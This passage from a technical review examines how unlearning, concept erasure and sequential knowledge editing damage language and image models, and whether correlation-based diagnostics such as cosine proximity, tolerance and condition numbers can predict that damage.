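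They measured damage by how much perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For both models and all three algorithms, it rose most on average for the forget set, less for other passages on the same topic and least for other topics. With GA on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value for the forget set, 3.80 times for the same topic and 2.42 times for other topics. On a logarithmic scale, the damage to other topics was 54% as large as the damage to the forget set. NPO and UNDIAL raised the perplexity of the forget set by only 5% to 65%.

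Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set. Their target was the ratio

log(perplexity rise on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity rise on the forget set)

where each rise is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set suffered as much as the forget set.

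The predictor uses 80 features, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary, how tightly each set clusters and the distance between the two sets' centres. These features come from the texts and a separate sentence-embedding model, so they contain no information about the activations of the model to be edited. In this respect they are more like correlations between labels than like tolerance.

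The researchers tried ridge regression and two decision-tree methods (random forest and XGBoost). They cross-validated on nine topics, leaving out one topic's forget sets at a time, and then tested on the tenth. The table shows the share of the ratio's variance that the predictions explained.

| Model and algorithm | Best method in cross-validation | The same method on the tenth topic | Best of the three on the tenth topic |
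|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, GA | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The middle column is the most realistic because an engineer has to choose a method before seeing the damage. In that column, the predictor worked very well for UNDIAL but explained only 50% to 57% of the variance for GA and NPO. The choice of method mattered a great deal for GA on Qwen, where XGBoost explained 87% of the variance in cross-validation but 26% on the tenth topic. All the test figures are rough because they cover one topic with ten forget sets.

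Some of this success may come from average fragility, because Su and colleagues hold out forget sets by topic but evaluate all the unlearned models on the same passages. Their maps of damage between topics show that some topics are more vulnerable than others, so a baseline that used only fragility would have been useful.

Su and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their study. A model's perplexity can rise without much effect on its answers, or stay the same while the answers change. The study used fixed settings for each algorithm, whereas engineers may tune them for each request. It didn't test methods such as RMU that act on the model's representations.

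### Conflicting rank correlations

An engineer who only wants to know which pairs to check first needs a good ranking, and the paper's figures for this disagree. In the discussion of applications, the best rank correlations between predicted and actual damage in cross-validation are 0.93 for GA, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO. The figures for Llama are much lower in a control experiment, which used the same target and the same form of cross-validation to find out how much the distance between the sets' centres could predict alone:

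| Algorithm | Centres only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The higher figures fit the other results better. If predictions explain 82% of the variance, as they did for GA on Llama, their ordinary correlation with the outcomes must be at least 0.90, and a rank correlation of 0.54 would then be very unusual. The control may have averaged correlations within smaller groups of pairs, which would remove the easy differences between groups. Su and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and it would be unwise to rely on the 0.93 until they do.

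The two columns of the control are still comparable if the researchers calculated them in the same way. For UNDIAL, the position of the centres alone ranked the damage as well as all 80 features did. For GA and NPO, adding the other features improved the ranking considerably.

### Collinearity in the predictor itself

Su and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression to find out which features matter, and its coefficients show the multicollinearity that VIFs are designed to detect. Among the forget-set features, the standard deviation of passage length has a coefficient of −0.050 when length is measured in words and +0.044 when it is measured in characters. These two features are nearly the same measurement, because passages with more words have more characters.

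If both features are in standard units, increasing both by one standard deviation lowers the forecast by only 0.006. Neither coefficient describes a separate cause of damage, so an engineer shouldn't try to reduce side effects by choosing passages with more variable word counts. The paper's conclusion that longer documents cause more damage calls for the same caution because it rests on several overlapping measures of length.

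The forecasts may still be accurate on similar text, as the superconductor regressions of Sharma and colleagues predicted well despite unstable weights. But this forecast depends partly on the difference between two almost identical features, so it could be wrong on text with unusually long words, such as chemical names, where the two features differ more.

The reported z-scores, −12.8 and 11.0, may be inflated. The 100 forget sets and 100 evaluation sets give up to 10,000 pairs, but a feature of the forget set takes only 100 different values. If the standard errors treat the pairs as independent, they could be too small by a factor of up to ten. At a factor of ten, neither coefficient would be clearly different from zero.

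The most important feature, the distance between the two sets' centres, has a coefficient of −0.077, and the cosine between the centres has one of +0.016. The two features measure much the same thing, and their opposite signs are consistent, since the cosine should rise as the distance falls. It is therefore safer to conclude that proximity increases damage than to conclude which measure of proximity is better.

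### Overlap between a kept and a forgotten example

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) derive the effect of proximity mathematically. They compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples, so they count only damage that retraining would have avoided.

Their first result concerns a linear regression with many more examples than dimensions. Someone removes one example, x_f, by taking T steps of gradient ascent on its squared error, with step size η. For any retained example x_q, the expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by

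⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ², with c = ([(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1] / ‖x_f‖²)²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ is the inner product of the two examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, and the exponent T is the number of steps.

In the proof, each step adds x_f to the weights, scaled in proportion to the current error on x_f. This multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², so that error grows exponentially. The same step changes the error on x_q by 2η⟨x_q, x_f⟩ times the current error on x_f. The total change over all steps is therefore proportional to the inner product, and squaring it gives the formula. The cross term is negligible in a large dataset because the original errors on the two examples are almost uncorrelated.

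If the examples have length one, their inner product is their cosine ρ, and the excess error is proportional to ρ². The tolerance of one example given the other is 1 − ρ², calculated without subtracting means, so the damage is proportional to 1 minus the tolerance. For a step size of 0.05, the formula gives these excess errors, in units of σ²:

| Cosine | Tolerance | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
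|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 21 |

Doubling the number of steps increases the damage 13-fold but leaves the examples in the same order of damage, much as changing the eraser did for a two-valued target. When examples differ in length, tolerance alone no longer predicts this order, because the longer of two retained examples with the same cosine is damaged more.

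This tolerance uses the raw cosine, whereas the one for erasure uses the cosine after whitening. The proof also shows that retraining changes the prediction for x_q in proportion to x_qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_f, where X is the table of training examples. This is a whitened inner product, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The side effects of exact deletion therefore depend on whitened overlap, while those of gradient ascent depend on raw overlap. At least in a linear model, a forecaster should whiten to predict the side effects of LEACE but not those of gradient ascent.

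### The span of several forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich's second result covers unlearning with random labels. The model is a logistic regression with at least as many dimensions as examples, and each step trains it on the forgotten examples with new labels chosen by coin flip. Let X_F be the table of forgotten examples, one per row. Without weight decay, the score of a retained example x_q differs from its score under retraining by

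α_qᵀ · (change in the forgotten examples' scores), with α_q = (X_F X_Fᵀ)⁻¹X_F x_q

The entries of α_q are the coefficients from regressing the retained example x_q on the forgotten ones. If x_q is 0.7 times one forgotten example plus 0.2 times another plus a part orthogonal to both, its score changes by 0.7 times the change in the first example's score plus 0.2 times the change in the second's.

This regression explains the projection of x_q onto the forget span, which is the set of all weighted sums of forgotten examples. The tolerance of x_q given all the forgotten examples together is the share of x_q's squared length that lies outside this span. The calculation is the same as for erasing several concepts at once, but with examples instead of concepts as the predictors. In both cases, pairwise similarities alone don't determine the tolerance, so a VIF could be useful here.

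The tolerance limits the damage without determining it. Random-label updates change the weights only within the forget span, so the change in the score can't exceed

√(1 − tolerance) · ‖x_q‖ · ‖change in the weights‖

The damage can be much smaller than a low tolerance suggests. Suppose x_q is the average of two forgotten examples with scores of 2 and −2. Its tolerance is 0, but when training on random labels pushes the two scores towards zero, the changes cancel and the score of x_q stays at 0. So although a high tolerance guarantees little damage for a given change in the weights, a low tolerance means only that damage is possible.

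Adding ordinary training on the retained examples helps less than it appears to. Dolgova and Stich prove that, as weight decay approaches zero, training on the whole retain set makes the model agree with a retrained model on every retained training example. But a new example can still have a component in the forget span, and its score will then be wrong. Random labels push the scores of forgotten examples to zero, whereas a retrained model might still classify them confidently from what it learned on the retained examples. An engineer who measures damage only on the retained training data could miss these errors.

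### Tests on image classifiers

In a first test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9. The digits closest to 9 in the network's representation lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

The main experiments removed some of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. A good method should forget the deleted couches but still recognise the retained ones. Influence unlearning, one of the methods in the table, estimates in a single calculation how the model's weights would have differed without the deleted images. The table shows accuracy on the retained training images.

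| Method | All classes, half the couches deleted | Couches only | All classes, 90% of couches deleted | Couches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 94.8% | 32.4% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 17.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 68.0% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 75.6% |

The overall averages hide most of the damage to couches. The 250 couches that remain in the first experiment are only 0.5% of the retained images, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With gradient ascent, couches account for about an eighth of the additional errors.

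The last row shows Dolgova and Stich's own method. It trains a small second network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and uses that network's predictions in place of random labels. This brings the targets closer to what a retrained model would predict.

The researchers also sorted images by their cosine similarity to the average deleted image. The unlearned model deviated most from the retrained model on the most similar images, both in the retain set and among new test images. They report the same pattern for five other classes and for photographs of house numbers.

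These tests support proximity as a predictor of damage, but they don't check whether damage in a trained network grows with the square of the cosine. They also can't test the projection onto the forget span, because the version of ResNet-56 made for such small photographs has only 64 features in its last hidden layer. A set of 250 deleted images will normally span all 64 dimensions, so every retained image would have a tolerance of zero and the projection couldn't rank them. An engineer with a large forget set would need a ridge penalty or a summary such as the average image.

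Dolgova and Stich suggest a check that takes little compute and needs no formula. They copy the model, take one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, and measure how much accuracy falls at each level of similarity. They use the result to decide how many neighbours to give the small network, but the check could also serve as a baseline for any forecast of damage.

Restoring accuracy on retained examples related to the forget set can undo some of the forgetting. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divided the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and the rest. After unlearning, they retrained on the related examples while holding the average loss on the forget set constant. Accuracy on the forget set still rose, because the loss fell on the forgotten examples most similar to the retained ones and increased on the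 others to compensate.

### Proximity in language models

Two other studies measured proximity inside language models. *GONE* (2026) calculated each retained fact's average cosine similarity to the facts to be forgotten, then measured the probability that the unlearned model gave the correct answer. That probability was 10% lower for the most similar quarter of the retained facts than for the least similar quarter. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forget set in representation space.

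Xu and colleagues also used the distances, computed before unlearning, to show the model nearby retained examples more often during training. Compared with choosing retained examples uniformly, this raised the score for related knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The distances barely changed during unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across the training steps on the data they checked. This stability is encouraging for forecasts, which have to rely on the intact model's representations.

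The same measure of entanglement can predict opposite outcomes under different unlearning algorithms. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact in the forget set was connected to other facts before unlearning. In the original models, better-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method called WHP, the correlations fell to 0.16 to 0.33 but stayed positive. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. The paper suggests that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the parameters that connected facts share. A forecast fitted to WHP results would therefore rank the surviving facts in the wrong order for gradient ascent.

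## Condition numbers and lost abilities in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing rewrites some of a language model's weights to change a single fact, such as the name of a country's president. One edit usually does little harm, but many edits to the same model eventually destroy general abilities such as summarising a conversation or answering questions. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that, on facts chosen to be hard to edit, nearly all methods caused a collapse in fewer than 60 edits. Some researchers blame the rising condition number of the edited weights. The condition number is also a regression diagnostic, so this work tests whether such a diagnostic can predict lost abilities.

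### How an edit changes a weight matrix

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, edit a matrix W inside a layer and treat it as a memory. A key k is the vector that reaches W when the model reads, say, "the president of the United States". The value v = Wk carries the answer to later layers. To replace v with v′, the editor looks for the change to W that disturbs other keys least on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the solution:

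W′ = W + (v′ − v)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. For the key q of some other fact, the output therefore changes by

(v′ − v) · (qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The side effect depends on the overlap between the two keys after whitening, much as the damage from LEACE depends on a whitened cosine. If the whitened keys have equal length and a cosine of 0.3, the other fact's value moves by 30% of the intended change. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) attributes the failure of long editing sequences to this kind of overlap, which it found in the whitened space but not in the original activations. Whitened overlap could in principle identify which facts are at risk, but studies of collapse have mostly used measures of W as a whole.

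### The perturbation argument

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, proposed the condition number κ of W, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high κ means the layer amplifies some input directions far more than others. κ contains no information about which concepts occur together, and it differs from the condition number Pan and colleagues computed for a set of steering directions.

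Ma and colleagues ask how far the key of an unrelated fact would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value. For a small edit ΔW, the main term of their upper bound on the relative movement is

κ · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

They conclude that each new edit can disturb stored facts more as κ rises. But ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, so it cancels, and the term is ‖ΔW‖ divided by the smallest singular value. The other terms simplify in the same way for the matrices studied, which have full rank and more columns than rows.

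This matters because Ma and colleagues found that the largest singular value kept growing during editing while the smallest hardly changed. Suppose these values start at 10 and 0.1, and an edit has norm 0.01. The term is 100 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.1. If the largest singular value grows to 1,000, κ rises from 100 to 10,000, but the term is still 10,000 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.1. The bound gets worse only if the edits get larger, so the argument does not explain why a rising condition number should cause a collapse.

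### PRUNE

The edits did add up to a large change in the weights. For LLaMA-2 7B, Ma and colleagues report the largest singular value of the running sum of the updates. MEND, the third method in the table, trains a separate network to produce the updates.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

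The condition number rose rapidly with all three methods, and general abilities often fell steeply at about the same time. With ROME and MEMIT, abilities were fairly stable for the first 50 edits and declined noticeably after 100. With MEND, they had already dropped after 20.

Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks any singular value of the summed updates that exceeds σ, the largest singular value of the original matrix. It replaces such a value s with σ + log(s/σ), where the base of the logarithm is adjustable. With σ = 10 and natural logarithms, a singular value of 935 would become 14.5.

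The table shows how editing concept definitions with ROME affected LLaMA-2 7B. All scores are percentages, and edit success is the share of new definitions that the final model recalled.

| Edits | Method | Reasoning | Summarisation | Question answering | Inference | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ROME | 75.1 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 24.7 | 49.2 |
| 20 | With PRUNE | 89.4 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 63.5 | 75.7 |
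| 50 | ROME | 20.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 55.4 |
| 50 | With PRUNE | 85.2 | 14.1 | 25.3 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| 200 | ROME | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 200 | With PRUNE | 72.9 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 46.2 | 35.8 |

PRUNE clearly preserved abilities here, though it helped MEND only up to about 20 edits. Shrinking the largest singular values also makes the whole update smaller, so the experiment does not show that the lower condition number was the cause.

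### Growth of the matrix norm

If the smallest singular value stays constant, the condition number is proportional to the largest singular value, which is itself a norm of the matrix. Ma and colleagues' data therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Other studies found the same growth by measuring norms directly. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, and the norm of the edited matrices always increased. Norms also increased in versions of Llama-2 7B that had received ordinary further training, without apparent harm. They suggest that growth is harmful when a few matrices grow and the rest of the network stays fixed. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, report that the sum of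 absolute weights in an edited layer of GPT2-XL rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27% in fine-tuning. Their method, which keeps each update small, preserved over 70% of general abilities.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain the growth with a feedback loop. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, an edit changes only what W does along k, and the squared norm of W changes by

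(‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their experiments, a larger W led the editor to choose longer new values, which enlarged W further, so the norm grew roughly exponentially. They broke the loop by rescaling every new value to its typical length in the unedited model. On LLaMA3-8B, this delayed the collapse of both MEMIT and PRUNE from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which confines updates to directions that barely affect stored knowledge, lasted 4,000 edits without the rescaling and more than 21,000 with it.

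Other measures also track the collapse. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how tightly the rows of W cluster in direction. Over 5,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B with six methods, this measure correlated strongly with editing performance. Many properties of an edited matrix change together as it deteriorates, so a correlation with one of them is weak evidence about the cause.

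### Damage to the dominant directions

Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, but the condition number doesn't depend on either. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's abilities depend on the directions with the largest singular values.

They first rebuilt the weight matrices of LLaMA3-8B from only the largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept 62.6% of its original performance on four language-understanding tasks. If the tasks have two possible answers, guessing could do about as well, because a model that started at 80% accuracy and then guessed would keep 62.5%.

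Next, they added random changes of equal total size to different groups of directions. Changes to the dominant directions reduced performance sharply, while changes to the weakest had little effect. But each group held a tenth of the sum of the singular values, so the dominant groups contained fewer directions and each of those directions received a larger change. This may account for some of the difference.

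Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20. Their measure of how well the dominant part of the matrix survived dropped sharply only after about round 15, roughly 500 edits after the rapid deterioration began, so it could not have served as an early warning.

Their method, REVIVE, removes every part of an update that involves a dominant input or output direction. The table shows edit success after 10,000 edits on two datasets, CounterFact (false facts) and ZsRE (questions with true answers). On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a collapsed model can still score about 50%.

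| Model and method | CounterFact | With REVIVE | ZsRE | With REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 62.3% | 95.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, PRUNE | 60.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 54.0% | 97.6% | 0.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-J, PRUNE | 52.9% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 63.1% |

The LLaMA3 models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits. With MEMIT alone, performance was close to zero after 3,000. REVIVE also improved edit success in a test with 20,000 edits. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes similar fine-tuning methods that keep updates away from the dominant directions to preserve what a model already knows.

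These results support protecting the dominant directions, but REVIVE also limits how much the norm grows. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. A fairer comparison would scale down MEMIT's updates until the norm grew as little as it does with REVIVE, and then check whether REVIVE still did better.

### Orthogonal editing

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, keep the condition number and the norm exactly constant. Their method, MOSE, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not change their length. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

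(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

so W and RW have the same singular values. Among all orthogonal matrices, MOSE chooses the one that best produces the new values while changing the outputs for a sample of existing keys as little as possible.

The table shows edit success, then locality, after 4,000 single edits on CounterFact. An edit succeeds here only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

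| Model | PRUNE | AlphaEdit | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.9% / 57.6% | 90.2% / 78.3% | 98.9% / 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% / 68.2% | 95.2% / 84.2% | 99.8% / 91.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 84.2% / 56.3% | 84.5% / 74.0% | 92.5% / 85.0% |

ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both measures for all three models. MOSE kept 95.7% of general abilities across inference, summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis tasks.

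A constant condition number can't fully explain this success. Replacing W with −W is also an orthogonal edit and leaves every singular value unchanged, but it reverses the sign of every value that W sends to later layers. MOSE avoids such edits because it also penalises changes to existing outputs. Some of its advantage comes from choosing which layers to edit for each fact, since the version that always edited the same layer did worst in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

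The condition number can also rise without harm. If an edit reduces the smallest singular value from 0.01 to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, the condition number rises a hundredfold, but each output changes by at most 0.0099 times the length of its key.

MOSE and REVIVE also preserve different properties of the matrix. MOSE keeps all the singular values but lets the output directions rotate, while REVIVE keeps the dominant directions but lets the norm grow by about half. Both work well, so neither property alone seems necessary for preserving abilities.

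### Conflicting scores for PRUNE

PRUNE is the most direct test of the condition-number explanation, but published results differ on how well it works. All figures below are for LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact.

| Study | Edits | Edits per step | Edit success with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 | 1 | 78.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 60.0% |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues | 15,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
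| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 20,877 | 1 | 49.9% |

Different definitions of success explain some of the variation. For the 1.2%, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the top prediction, whereas for the 49.9% and 60.0% the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. But Xu and colleagues' 78.9% after 4,000 single edits is hard to reconcile with the collapse Liu, Zhu and colleagues found after 400. How often the researchers applied PRUNE may matter. When Ma and colleagues applied it repeatedly instead of once during 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, edit success rose from 56.8% to 84.6%.

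### Predicting which abilities will fail

The main evidence that the condition number predicts lost abilities is that both change as edits accumulate. The number of edits would correlate similarly with the losses. A stronger test would apply many different edit sequences of equal length and check whether the condition number after 50 edits predicts the losses after 100 edits better than the norm does.

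Even a successful test would show only that the condition number predicts a general decline. In the experiment with edited concepts, going from 20 to 50 ROME edits without PRUNE removed 97% of the remaining score on inference, 77% on question answering, 72% on reasoning and 55% on summarisation. The edited matrix has only one condition number at each point, which can't predict the order of these losses. There is also no order to predict once every ability has collapsed. Liu, Gu and colleagues found that scores on all four of their tasks were close to zero after 15,000 edits with the older methods.

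The size of a single update can give an earlier warning because an engineer can compute it before changing the model. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced sudden collapses to individual edits with extremely large updates. A corrected implementation made the updates much smaller and allowed 5,000 edits to GPT-J without a collapse.

An engineer could try to predict which ability an edit will damage by collecting keys q from texts for each task and computing the average length of ΔWq before applying the edit. Unlike the condition number, this gives a separate score for each ability. However, it measures the disturbance only where it enters the network, and later layers may amplify or suppress it.

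## Side effects found after unlearning and concept erasure

A forecast based on correlations can predict damage only to concepts that someone has listed and labelled. Several research groups have instead examined models after erasure or unlearning to see what got worse. Some of the damage they found affects concepts close to the target, as a correlation-based forecast would have predicted. Other damage affects unrelated subjects or takes a form that no list of concepts would contain.

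### Related concepts in image generators

Researchers also erase concepts from text-to-image models, usually to stop them from drawing copyrighted characters, artists' styles or nudity. Stable Diffusion, the model in all the image studies below, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt guiding each step. Erasure succeeds here if the target concept no longer appears in the pictures, even if a probe could still detect it in the activations.

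In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased 25 concepts one at a time and tested how well the model could still generate each of the others. The 25 fell into five groups of related concepts, such as dog breeds and musical instruments. For each concept, the researchers generated 500 images and counted how often an image classifier's top five predictions included the correct label.

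Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, reduced its detection rate to zero and sharply lowered the rates of the other dogs. Most concepts in the other four groups hardly changed. The rest of the map shows the same pattern. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on most of the 25 concepts. A forecast based on similarity would have included most of this damage.

Overlap with the target can't explain the losses for "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church's bells), which got worse whichever concept was erased. Before any erasure, the classifier recognised these two only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". Average fragility, measured on other erasures, would have predicted these losses.

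The damage was also asymmetric, since erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Under the tolerance formula, this can happen if one of the two concepts was easier to read at the start. That probably doesn't explain the asymmetry here, because almost all the concepts started near 100%.

The damage also depended on what the model learned to draw instead. Bui and colleagues' method trains the model to treat the erased concept's prompt like a replacement prompt. An empty replacement prompt did about as much damage as an unrelated concept. A closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel, did less damage, and a synonym did the least but hardly erased the target. A forecast based only on the target and the kept concepts can't predict these differences.

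### Similar, paired and distant concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) sorts kept concepts by their relationship to the erased one. Its benchmark, EraseBench, includes objects that look alike (tigers after erasing cats), artists with similar styles, and pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the intended concept in the images. UCE calculates the weight change with a formula, and the other four erasers involve training.

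| Eraser | Erased objects | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Recognition also fell for members of the same category as the target, such as guppies and koi after erasing goldfish. It dropped from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE and to 36.7% with Receler.

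With every eraser, paired concepts such as the sun and the moon lost about as much as similar-looking objects, or more, even though paired concepts need not look alike. How often people mention two concepts together may therefore matter as much as visual similarity. But the benchmark tests only related concepts, so we can't tell from these figures how much worse they fared than unrelated ones.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) covers both in a larger test, using 79 everyday objects, each in 64 versions with different sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". Kept concepts lost more accuracy the closer they were to the erased concept in CLIP's text embeddings. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, the model could no longer draw a blue chair, whichever of the tested erasers was used. Cosine similarity would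 have been somewhat useful for predicting these losses.

However, the average losses were also large. Accuracy on the kept prompts fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five erasers. When a single object is the target, nearly all of the 5,056 prompts count as kept and most have little to do with that object, so damage to close neighbours alone could not lower the average this much.

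These results are hard to reconcile with the others. Bui and colleagues found little damage to most unrelated concepts, and UCE lowered scores for similar-looking objects by only 2.3 points on EraseBench. The studies used different erasers and prompts, and a prompt that specifies size, colour and material may be easier to disrupt than a simple one. A forecaster who tests only simple prompts could therefore underestimate the damage.

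### Knowledge holes in language models

In language models, standard benchmarks can miss most of the damage from unlearning. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

First, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, a text about bomb-making might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to turn these questions into new ones. The worse the unlearned model answered a new question, the higher the reward, and further rewards encouraged variety. They kept the questions with the worst answers and removed invalid questions and any that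 could be answered from the forget set.

The table shows how many answers another language model gave the lowest score, 1 out of 10. These answers were mostly incomplete or meaningless. At most 1% of the original models' answers scored this low. RMU was used to unlearn a set of biology texts, while LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD were used to unlearn 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, and NPOGD uses negative preference optimisation.

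| Algorithm | Keyword questions failed | Searched questions failed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

Ko and colleagues selected the searched questions for their bad answers, so the figures for those questions don't measure how common knowledge holes are. The 98.7% for RMU means that about 74 of 75 selected questions failed. The keyword questions are a fairer measure because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Between a third and three quarters of them still failed, while MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points.

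Whether a correlation-based forecast could have predicted the failures depends on the unlearning algorithm. After RMU, the failures that the search found were on subjects close to the target, such as vaccines, viral genetics and diagnostics. The search had started partly from 800 questions based on Wikipedia articles, so it had plenty of chances to find failures elsewhere. A list of kept concepts that included vaccines and immunology could have covered much of this damage.

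For the other three algorithms, the search also found questions about cooking, folklore, entertainment and history. When asked how to recognise an edible mushroom, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over. Few people would predict that unlearning drugs and weapons would affect questions about mushrooms. The variety may partly reflect the starting questions, which included TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions that covers myths, law and nutrition. But TruthfulQA was also the retain set, so many of these failures occurred on questions similar to text that the training was supposed to protect.

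### Timing and chance

The damage from LLMU came late in training. The table shows the same training run at three points, with harmful answers counted on the 50 forgotten samples.

| Training step | Harmful answers | Keyword questions failed | Average score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0.0% | 7.2 |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% | 7.0 |
| 740 | 0% | 38.5% | 3.4 |

Between steps 600 and 740, training eliminated the last two harmful answers and caused nearly all the failures on keyword questions. The correlations in the original model are the same wherever training stops, so they can't predict this change. Even at step 600, the search found questions that the model answered badly.

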